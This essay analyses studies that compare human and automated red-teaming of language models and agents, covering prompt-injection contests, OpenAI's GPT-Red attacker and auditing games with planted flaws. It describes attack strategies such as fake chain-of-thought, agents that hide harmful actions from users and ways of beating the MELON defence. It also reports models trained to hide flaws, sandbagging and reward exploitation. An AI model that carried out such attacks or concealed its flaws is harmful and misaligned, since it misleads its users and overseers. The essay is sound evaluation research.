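Crucible is a website, run by the security company Dreadnode, where people try to break applications built on language models, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Both figures count a challenge as solved however many attempts it took. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

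"Automated" here means that a person wrote or ran a script, so the comparison is between people with and without a tool. Users didn't report whether they used a script, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from their behaviour. They first classified sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and those with ten or fewer requests as manual. They then used a statistical classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious cases. Because a session counted as automated if either language model classified it that way, some manual sessions were probably misclassified.

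Under these rules, the comparison partly measures persistence. Someone who sent three messages and gave up counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8. On the hardest challenge, 0.03% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 8 independent attempts would have a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least once, and 472 would have a 13% chance. Making more attempts is a real benefit of automation, but it doesn't show that the scripts chose better attacks.

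The users also chose whether to automate. Those able and willing to write a script were probably more skilled and determined than the rest, and might have done better by hand too.

The choice of which challenges to automate explains little of the gap between automated and manual success rates. People used automation in 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs. If those 347 had succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge, about 48% would have succeeded overall, almost the same as the actual manual rate. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though fewer than ten people had used it on many of them. The gap therefore reflects differences in who automated, how long they kept trying and what the scripts added, and the data can't separate these.

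Of the 347 cases, 160 were purely automated and had a success rate of 76.9%. In the other 187, people also worked by hand, and the rate was 63.1%. This doesn't mean that manual work made things worse, because people are likely to try both methods when they keep failing and have no reason to if their first script succeeds.

When people working by hand succeeded, they were usually faster than those using automation, by a factor of about five at the median. The median time on one challenge, extracting a hidden string, was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation. But Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge in five minutes is unlikely to write a script for it, so the easy cases end up in the manual group. The times also include any breaks users took between their first submission and the successful one.

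Scripts did better on some challenges that connected the model to another system. In one, a chatbot had access to a film database but was supposed to keep one of its tables secret. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, after most people would have given up. Mulla and colleagues say that automated solutions to this challenge took about half as long as manual ones (82 minutes against 167), but a table in their paper lists no manual solutions to it.

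The study recommends that people come up with promising approaches and let scripts try the variations. This is sensible advice, but the study doesn't test it, because nobody assigned users to work that way.

### One search against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison in October 2025, using 29 scenarios that both their search and the entrants in their contest had attempted. Each scenario combined a pair of AgentDojo tasks with a model and sometimes a defence. More than 500 people took part in the contest. The website hid the models' real names and which models had a defence.

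| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Search, one run of up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried every scenario | Less than 69% |

The search's 69% corresponds to 20 scenarios, and the best person's 75% to about 22. A gap of two scenarios could easily be due to chance, particularly since Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results varied a lot between runs. The individual results are also rough because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

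The three people who tried every scenario were probably more committed than most entrants. If so, a typical entrant would have done worse against the search than these three did.

The crowd's advantage was much larger, but up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search ran only once, with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved the search considerably. They also found that people, as a group, used queries more efficiently, with the best entrant needing as few as 50 queries.

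Overlap between the scenarios may have helped the human entrants. The contest used one pair of tasks for each of its five defences and repeated that pair with several models, so an entrant who found an attack on one model could try it on the next.

The search seems to have worked less well on some models than on others. On a larger set of AgentDojo tasks, it succeeded on every task against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. Against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded on 75% of tasks, with a median of 58. Adding Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust, lowered the success rate to 47% for GPT-5 Mini but only to 99% for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believed that a larger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

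They concluded that people remained a valuable complement to automated attacks "at least for now". That was a fair reading of the results, although the search had already matched or beaten the individual people it could be compared with.

### A contest with no automated entrants

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues described a contest in which 464 entrants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. People succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a graphical interface (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). OpenAI later used the contest to compare people with programs, which the contest itself had not done.

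Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. But no attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model, worked on Opus. Replayed attacks succeeded on Opus only 2.5% of the time, even though entrants who attacked it directly had broken 13 of its 37 scenarios. Replaying old attacks can therefore greatly understate how vulnerable a particular model is to people who attack it directly.

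### What the 13% measures

OpenAI built an internal copy of this contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says this attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. In their paper, Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate but don't give the formula. The contest's figures are inconsistent with two obvious interpretations of that rate.

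| Possible meaning of the 13% | Evidence from the contest or the paper |
|---|---|
| Share of all human attempts that succeeded | Too high: no model exceeded 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios that at least one person broke | Too low: the lowest figure for any model was 35% |
| Share of human submissions that succeeded | 12.8%, but for all 13 models together |
| Share of stored human attacks that worked on GPT-5.1 | Fits the method that the paper describes |

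The last reading seems most likely. Wallace and colleagues describe a dataset of environments that already contained human-written attacks. They replaced each of these with a new attack written by GPT-5.5 or GPT-Red. The 13% would then be the average success rate of the original attacks on GPT-5.1. The announcement fits this reading less well, because it describes people and GPT-Red as independently proposing attacks against GPT-5.1.

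If OpenAI did replay stored attacks, people had probably written most of them for other models. In the collection of 2,679 attacks, only 109, or about 4%, came from successes against GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have used a different selection.

The results for GPT-5.5 also suggest that the human attacks weren't adapted to the target. When GPT-5.5 had to write one attack without testing it, it did about as well as people, even though entrants in the real contest could revise their attacks before submitting them.

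The same collection holds at most nine attacks for any combination of model and scenario, so the 109 attacks on GPT-5.1 must come from at least 13 scenarios. The contest's two main waves had 37 scenarios in total, and people could attack GPT-5.1 only in the second. If the waves had equal numbers of scenarios, people successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in at least about 70% of the scenarios open to them. They made fewer attempts on it than on any other model.

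GPT-Red's 84% may still be higher than the crowd's figure, but the gap would be much smaller than OpenAI reported. GPT-Red would probably have a large lead over a typical entrant working alone.

### What else the copy changed

GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 and get detailed feedback before choosing a final attack, while contest entrants had much less information about why a draft had failed.

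The target's reasoning setting may also have differed. The contest turned off extended reasoning for most models, including GPT-5.1, while Wallace and colleagues used roughly the "high" reasoning setting in related tests of their own models. If they did the same here, some of the human attacks may have failed because the model reasoned before acting. Dziemian and colleagues noted that their entrants' most effective strategy, which imitates a model's reasoning, might work less well on models that do reason.

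Wallace and colleagues describe the stored human attacks as based on function calling, in which a model acts by sending structured commands to other software. OpenAI's copy of the contest may therefore have left out the scenarios with a graphical interface. It's also unclear whether attacks in the copy had to stay hidden from the user. If only the human attackers had to follow that rule, their task was harder. Filters outside the model probably don't explain the gap, since neither the contest nor the copy was meant to include them.

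GPT-Red had a far larger budget than the contest. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent commercial model, while the contest had a $40,000 prize pool. The difference matters less to OpenAI, which can reuse GPT-Red on every new model, than to a company deciding how to test one product.

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who might find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that it would not.

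### Evidence that doesn't depend on the human figure

The comparisons between automated attackers are more reliable, because all of them worked on the same scenarios against the same model. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could test its drafts than when it had to write one attack without feedback. GPT-Red, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further, did better still. It had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tests, and it also tended to run more tests. Both feedback and training therefore made the attacker stronger, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how the 13% is interpreted.

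In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers the same number of queries. The one that revised its attack after each response succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. Revising in this way is much like how a person works, and the people in the 2024 study could do it while the programs could not.

GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent on ten tasks that involved stealing data. The attacker could move between tasks and apply what it learned on one to the next. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to find new successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times, so the difference doesn't come from a single run.

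In a third test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that managed the prices and stock of a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The test shows that an attack developed in simulation could work on a system in use. It doesn't show whether GPT-Red was better than a human attacker, because nobody gave a person the same task.

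### Why the order changed

One reason is that automated attackers have gained abilities that only people had in the 2024 study. According to *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for automated red teaming, fixed, template-based attacks often had success rates below 20% against leading models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The most effective attacks now adapt to the model's answers, continue over several turns rather than a single message, or use several agents working together.

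The language models that write the attacks have also become more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers' success also correlated with their scores on the social science questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This may be because persuading a model takes some of the same skills as understanding people, though a correlation can't establish that.

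In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red had a capability gap in its favour, since it started from GPT-5.5 and attacked the older GPT-5.1. Against GPT-5.6, which was newer than GPT-Red, its success rate per attempt was below 4%. That drop doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that human red-teamers could face the same problem once models surpass them. Results from human attackers don't yet show this. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest with 13 models and found only a weak link, possibly due to chance, between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on those questions, but people succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. How a developer trains a model seems to affect human attackers' success more than the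 model's capability does.

The remaining reason is that the two studies define the human result differently. Nasr and colleagues' crowd scored 100% because one success by anyone was enough. The 13% in OpenAI's comparison probably scores stored human attacks one at a time. Nasr and colleagues would have reported a close contest in 2025 if they had scored people individually, and OpenAI would probably have reported a fairly close one in 2026 if it had scored the whole crowd together. Programs did gain on people between the two studies, but this choice explains much of the size of the reversal.

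### Human-written tests and automated conversations in late 2026

Developers' reports now often include both kinds of test. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave results for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, and for several competitors. People wrote 100 test conversations for each of 15 categories of harm, and about half of the conversations were adversarial. In a separate automated test, a language model played a malicious user. It began with a legitimate request to an agent, then pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to the agent's replies.

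The table shows six of the models. The first column of figures is an average over the 15 categories, and higher is better. In the other two columns, lower is better. The second column of figures comes from a test in which the model had to continue a task that had already reached an unsafe step.

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected, human-written conversations | Harmful compliance at a fixed step | Harmful compliance with an automated user |
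|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 89% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Muse Glimmer | 86% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% | 0.9% | 47.0% |
| Inkling 1T | 79% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The six models ranked very differently on the human-written conversations and against the automated user. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst on the human-written conversations and best against the automated user. GPT-OSS-120B refused 84% of the human-written harmful requests but gave harmful help in nearly half of the automated user's attempts. A developer who used only one of these tests would have misjudged at least one of the models.

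These results don't fairly compare people with programs. The human-written conversations tested chat replies and were fixed in advance, so their writers couldn't adapt to each model's answers. The automated user attacked agents that could use tools, and its test left out weapons and hacking. The scoring also differed, because the chat test counted any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the reply withheld the dangerous details.

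The two automated columns are easier to compare, since both report tests of agents on the same categories of harm. Inkling 1T never took the unsafe step when the test presented it at a fixed point, but it complied in 37% of the adaptive conversations. The adaptive test also counted partial steps towards the harmful goal as failures, which explains some of the difference. Even so, a near-zero score on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how a model would behave under continued pressure.

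### What automation still leaves to people

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and that they plan to expand all three. They did train it on some image attacks, and it learned to produce convincing ones, including a fake coffee-shop receipt with a web address for sending out stolen data. The 84% comes from single-turn prompt injections, whereas the people in the 2024 study succeeded with multi-turn jailbreaks, which combine two of the areas where GPT-Red had less training. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's result whether people or GPT-Red would do better at those jailbreaks today.

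These gaps are limitations of GPT-Red more than of automation in general. The automated user in the tests of Beam held conversations of up to 15 turns, and many of the attacks that *OpenRT* covers also span multiple turns.

Dreadnode, the company behind Crucible, has since built an agent that chooses and runs attacks from a plain description of the goal. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped develop the agent, told the site that skilled people are still better at "nuanced long-horizon reasoning", at social engineering that depends heavily on context, and at attacking new kinds of system that few people have attacked before. He has little reason to understate what the agent can do, but he is judging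 from experience, since nobody has formally compared it with expert humans.

Automated attackers can also refuse to write attacks. Dheekonda described cases in which the model running the agent classified the tester's goal as harmful and refused, particularly on subjects such as self-harm and weapons. For the Llama Scout tests, Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 instead, both to attack and to judge the results. OpenAI can avoid this problem by using internal models that it hasn't trained to refuse. Outside testers usually don't have access to such models, so their automated tests may be weakest on the most dangerous subjects.

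When a tool reports hundreds of critical failures in an afternoon, its operator also has to work out which ones are real, which are errors by the judge, and which matter. Help Net Security expects red-teamers to spend more of their time on this sorting and less on setting up attacks.

OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red. Its main argument for automation is that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and don't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. This argument doesn't require GPT-Red to be better than people, because a program only as good as an average contest entrant would still be useful for training if it could produce attacks all day.

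## Failures that nobody has specified

The electric bicycle's controllers could have met all three of their requirements and still drained the battery halfway through a ride, because nobody had written a requirement about power. Failures like this give engineers a reason to keep people on a testing team even when a search finds violations faster. The argument runs as follows:

1. An automated search needs an objective that a program can compute.
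2. Such an objective measures a failure that somebody has already described.
3. A search can therefore find only the kinds of failure that somebody has described.

If the argument is right, it matters most when there is no complete description of what would count as a failure. This is normally the case for a general-purpose assistant. It is true even of the transmission, because its ten requirements cover only what the competition scores, not everything a driver might complain about.

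### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of guided search but not of all automated testing. Random sampling needs no score to choose its inputs, and a person can read the results and decide which ones are failures. But reading is slow, and a tester who reads 500 random replies has about a 5% chance of seeing a failure that appears in one reply in 10,000. Language models weaken the premise further, because a model can generate the next input from a reply without computing a score.

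GPT-Red's training fits the second premise well, since OpenAI specifies in each environment what counts as a successful attack. The search at Delphi fits it less well, because engineers decided afterwards which of the worst cases were violations, although someone still had to decide beforehand to measure overshoot.

An objective can also be much vaguer than that. Petri is an automated auditor that expands short written instructions into long conversations with a model, then grades each conversation for how concerning and how bizarre it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with 106 starting instructions on each model they tested and kept the 50 conversations with the highest combined grades. Nobody had to specify which bizarre behaviour to look for, so Petri can find any failure that the grading model rates as odd. But those ratings depend on what the grader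 learned in training, and Petri will miss any failure that the grader rates as normal.

The conclusion therefore holds for narrow objectives and becomes weaker as the objective gets broader. Failures are also harder to verify when the objective is broad, because a program can confirm that an email went to an attacker's address but can't determine from a log entry whether a conversation was bizarre.

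### New routes to a known failure

A search can surprise its operators by finding a new route to a failure somebody had already described, meaning an unfamiliar type of input that causes it. For example, an email assistant might obey a planted instruction written in a style no tester has seen before. It would be more surprising if the search found a new kind of failure, meaning behaviour that breaks no written requirement but that people would call a failure once they saw it. For example, the assistant might start signing emails with the name of a former employee when nobody had thought to forbid it.

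An automated search could in principle find new routes to a failure, because an objective that scores only the outcome doesn't restrict the input. The evidence on how often searches do this is mixed. Nasr and colleagues report that their search tried various encodings, languages, formats and disguises without specific guidance, but that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. That is weaker evidence than a systematic comparison would give. The language model that wrote the attacks had also probably been trained on much of the published work on prompt injection, which would have made familiar ideas more likely.

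The same search could adapt to an unfamiliar defence. One defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time on a neutral task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about it. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full information about the defence, it quickly found a strategy suited to that check, and its success rate rose to 95%.

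OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its own attacker, GPT-Red. In its announcement, the company says an early version found a "novel class" of direct prompt injections, called Fake Chain-of-Thought. Their success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Contest entrants had used a strategy with the same name, "Fake Chain of Thought", which Dziemian and colleagues list first among the 27 strategies they identified, with 13,878 uses and a success rate of 4.3%. OpenAI's attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker writes the user's message, while contest entrants planted text in material that the agent read. Damianakis and Psounis would treat that as a difference in delivery, not in how the attack is built. If the two strategies share more than a name, people had also thought of the main idea.

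It is unclear who thought of it first. OpenAI cites the contest as work from 2025 and says it trained GPT-Red's precursors over the six months before July 2026, which suggests that the entrants were earlier, but neither source dates the discovery. The discoveries may not have been independent, since OpenAI helped design the contest and received data on attacks against its own models. This hardly matters for OpenAI's purposes, because a route that its model can't yet resist is worth finding even if outsiders already know it.

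Lists of strategies are also a poor place to look for new ones. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model write more than 150,000 descriptions of the strategies in their data, grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced the clusters to 27. A strategy that one entrant invented and used a few times could easily have been merged into a larger cluster.

The type of search probably matters. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that a search that makes small changes to known attacks will stay close to those attacks, because wide gaps separate attacks built in different ways. If they are right, this would help explain why an attacker trained on many scenarios might find attacks that a program for rewriting old ones would miss.

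In all these cases, someone had named the failure before the search began. The model obeyed an instruction that it should have ignored.

### The user's own voice

GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices is closer to a new kind of failure. A search that scored the wording of replies for harm would probably have missed it, because the words could be harmless even when the model spoke them in the user's voice. The failure is related to the risk of people using generated voices for fraud or impersonation, but here nobody had asked the model to imitate anyone.

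Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then specified that the assistant should keep to its preset reference voices, and built evaluations to detect departures from them. After that, an automated search could also have looked for failures, because a program can measure how far a recorded voice is from a reference voice and look for conversations that increase the distance.

OpenAI staff follow a similar procedure after other human campaigns, working out which findings an existing policy covers. When no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Most automated searches lack this step because the judge applies a policy before anyone sees the results.

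People also find new ways past a model's defences, as well as unexpected abilities. Testers of DALL-E found indirect descriptions that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64. This ability was not itself a failure, but it suggested a risk, so OpenAI studied whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read.

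OpenAI chose to publish these examples. They show that human testers sometimes notice new kinds of failure, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens and none about the failures that every tester missed.

### Exploring before searching

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, tried to make this kind of noticing part of an automated method. They argue that red-teaming adds little if a program can already recognise the failure, because the developer could use the same program to filter the model's training data or its replies. That is true only if the program is cheap and accurate enough to run on everything, and a check of what an agent has already done comes too late to prevent it. But their point identifies a harder task, in which the tester starts with only a rough idea of what a failure would look like. Their method has three steps:

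1. Explore: take a large sample of the model's outputs, group similar ones together, and draw evenly from the groups so that people see a wide range of behaviour.
2. Establish: have people label these outputs, revising the set of labels if it doesn't fit, and train a classifier on the results.
3. Exploit: use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompts whose replies the classifier labels as failures. This attacker also earns reward for making its prompts differ from one another.

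They first tested the method by looking for toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a small early model. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. It labelled under 1% of the model's ordinary output as toxic, compared with 31% of the model's replies to the attacker's prompts. Without the reward for variety, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies were toxic. The experiment tested whether the three steps work together, but not whether they could discover unspecified failures, because the classifier already defined toxicity.

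The second experiment looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3. Casper and colleagues added a third label, "neither", after examining the model's output and finding that many statements were opinions, or too vague or obscure to call true or false. Contractors then used common knowledge to label 20,000 statements, marking about 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. A classifier trained on these labels marked 30% of the original statements as false, compared with 74% of the replies to the attacker's prompts.

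For comparison, they trained another classifier on an existing collection of true and false claims, which had no third label. The attacker raised the share of replies that this classifier marked as false from 61% to 95%, but the replies showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were violent or toxic and made no factual claim. The first classifier seems to have been harder to exploit because humans had judged this particular model's output. The third label alone doesn't explain the difference, since a classifier trained on the same statements with the same three labels assigned by ChatGPT was also easy to exploit.

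The 74% is only the classifier's own estimate. In validation, the classifier recognised 44% of the false statements and 19% of those labelled "neither". The attackers also settled on American politics, a subject that barely appeared among the labelled falsehoods. Casper and colleagues infer that the classifier had learned to recognise false political statements in general. The attackers may instead have moved to a subject on which the classifier had too little training data to judge reliably. Several of the published replies are too garbled to be either true or false.

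The method can refine an idea of failure, but Casper and colleagues started with one, falsehood. They leave to future work the case where a tester has no prior idea of what might go wrong. The first step can also miss rare failures. If a behaviour appears in one sentence in a million, a sample of 80,000 sentences (the number they drew from GPT-2-xl) has about an 8% chance of including it. An ordinary sample may never include failures that appear only in response to unusual prompts.

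### Requirements taken from documents

Requirements can also come from a developer's own documents. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are reports that developers publish about a model's risks, test results and expected behaviour. The researchers treated the cards' statements on self-harm and mental health, violent and harmful content, and fairness and bias as requirements, and looked for counterexamples.

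| Claims in the two system cards | Number |
|---|---|
| Identified | 56 |
| Testable by sending prompts to the model | 29 |
| Testable, and relevant to at least one request in the chosen benchmark | 17 |
| Testable by checking whether the model refuses | 11 |
| Testable by refusal and relevant to the benchmark | 9 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed failure | 6 |

Outside testers can't check nearly half of the claims, 27 in all, by prompting the model. Of these, 18 concern the model's internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat. Six concern one component, such as a safety filter, in isolation. No prompt could settle the other three.

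Moshood and colleagues started with 97 harmful requests. Each model refused more than 95% of them. A program randomly reworded the requests to make 1,836 variants, and the researchers looked for cases in which a model refused the original but answered a variant. This comparison doesn't require anyone to describe each harmful reply in advance. Automated judges flagged 312 such cases, but people confirmed only 19. In about half of the flagged cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model was right to answer.

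Whether a confirmed failure contradicts a claim depends partly on interpretation. Opus 4.8 declined to answer some questions in a question-answering test for bias, and the card says that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues say that a reply listing ethnic slurs contradicts this claim. Most people would call that reply a failure, but the claim could be read as covering only the bias test. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict.

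All 25 of the claims that Moshood and colleagues found in GPT-5.5's system card concern violent and harmful content. But 4 of the model's 11 confirmed failures were on fairness and bias, so they contradicted none of those claims. Tests based only on this card would not have included the requests that exposed these 4 failures. The researchers found them because they sent both models the same set of requests.

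A search can therefore draw more requirements from documents than one tester would think of. But the developer chooses what to write down, and a behaviour that nobody at the company expected won't be in the card until someone notices it.

### Finding a planted flaw

It is hard to measure how well anyone finds undescribed failures, because nobody knows how many there are. In auditing games, researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it without telling them what it is.

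Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two such games from 2025. In Anthropic's, three of four human teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded it. With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In the other game, some models were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors with only black-box access could not reliably tell which ones. The auditors' access seems to matter, at least for flaws that look like a lack of ability.

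AI agents have played the first game too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal activity. It found the flaw in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was that it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

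Ten independent runs, each with a 13% success rate, would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports were correct. A tester can replay a counterexample against a written requirement, but for a flaw nobody has specified, the tester first has to turn each report into a requirement and then check whether the model breaks it.

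Comparing the agent's 13% with the human teams' three out of four would be unfair, because a team is more like several runs than one. The agent also dates from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

*AuditBench* covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 flaws into copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using four combinations of training methods for each flaw, which gave 56 models. The flaws include deferring to users even when they are wrong and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Further training made the models less likely to admit to their flaws. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the flaw at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

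| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations that Petri had already collected | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Replies with openings chosen by a second model | 51.6% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

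In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the results. When the agent used the same three techniques by itself, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model. Trying many varied prompts seems to have helped more here than adding another way to look inside the model, although inspecting internal activity helped on some of the easier models.

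The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their flaw from written descriptions. When models had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

These agents contradict the simplest form of the argument's conclusion, because they are programs and they often found the flaw although nobody told them what it was. They did not compute a score for each attempt, so the argument's first premise is wrong.

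### How a planted flaw differs from an unknown one

The auditors in these games know that there is something to find, whereas a developer testing a new model doesn't know how many serious flaws it has, if any. The games also allow ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, but a company would have to investigate all ten.

A planted flaw may be easier to find because its training was narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. But they also gave their models extra training to hide the planted flaws, which could make them harder to find. GPT-4o's accidental imitation of users' voices was not hidden, and anyone who heard it could notice. Planted flaws are therefore probably easier to find than real flaws that a model conceals, but they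 could be harder to find than many ordinary accidents.

The researchers didn't remove the oddities that Llama already had, so an agent might report a real problem that nobody had planted, and the game would count that guess as wrong. Automatic scoring requires someone to have described the right answer beforehand, so an auditing game can only measure how well an auditor finds flaws that someone else already knows about.

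### What people are prepared to see

One objection to relying on people is that they, too, notice only what their training and instructions have prepared them for. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who poses it and who might be harmed. They note that this gives the findings a clear rationale, but the hypothesis also directs testers' attention. So does the interface, since a data-labelling form steers testers towards specific tasks while an ordinary chat window encourages them to explore.

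People can also see a failure and not recognise it. In Casper and colleagues' study, contractors labelled a statement as true when it said that camels store water in their humps, a common misconception. Two contractors labelled each statement, and they agreed about 60% of the time. Adding more labellers would help with careless mistakes, but not with misconceptions that most people share.

The AI auditors had the same difficulty. One of the planted flaws made a model grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditors mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users too readily. Sycophancy is a well-known fault of language models, so the auditors may have fitted what they saw to a familiar category.

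Summaries of Petri's conversations also directed the agents' search, much as a brief would. Agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that didn't, and half of the runs with summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. On the model that deferred to users, the summaries raised the number of runs that found the flaw from 17 to 41 out of 64. On a model that withheld information from people who might harm animals, the number fell from 60 to 37.

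The objection is therefore largely right, but people still have an advantage over narrow searches. A tester hired to look for dangerous advice can also report that the voice sounds wrong, even if the brief didn't mention voices. A search that scores only how dangerous the advice is can't detect that problem. An AI agent can report it if its instructions allow it to report anything strange. The freedom to report something outside the objective seems to matter most, and people have so far had it more often than programs.

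People's advantage may also shrink. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more and more knowledge to judge the output of capable models. A chemist, for example, may recognize a dangerous procedure that a tester without that training would miss. Recruiting testers from different fields and countries helps because they are less likely to miss the same failures.

### People name the failure and search maps it

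Since people and programs tend to miss different things, developers can use one after the other. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI first gave human testers open-ended instructions, and they found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these and had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones the testers had used. A classifier then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable. With this automated evaluation, OpenAI could measure the same problems in each new version with little effort.

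In the invented example of the chatbot that gave customers the wrong refund terms, a search could build on what a tester finds. Suppose the tester notices a reply promising a refund within 60 days, when the shop allows only 30. The team writes a requirement that a program can check: any refund period in a reply must be 30 days. A search then varies the product, the country and the wording, and finds the error in 40% of replies to questions about sale items but almost nowhere else. The tester could have found the same pattern only by asking hundreds of nearly identical questions.

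The new requirement covers only the refund period. If the chatbot also tells customers that returning an item is free when it isn't, the search will count those replies as passes. Casper and colleagues needed their third label because their first description of the failure didn't fit what the model produced, and most first descriptions will probably need similar changes. So someone has to keep reading replies after the search has begun, including those that passed. If one in 100 passing replies is wrong about the cost of returns, someone who reads 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but will recognise the mistake only if they know what the shop charges.
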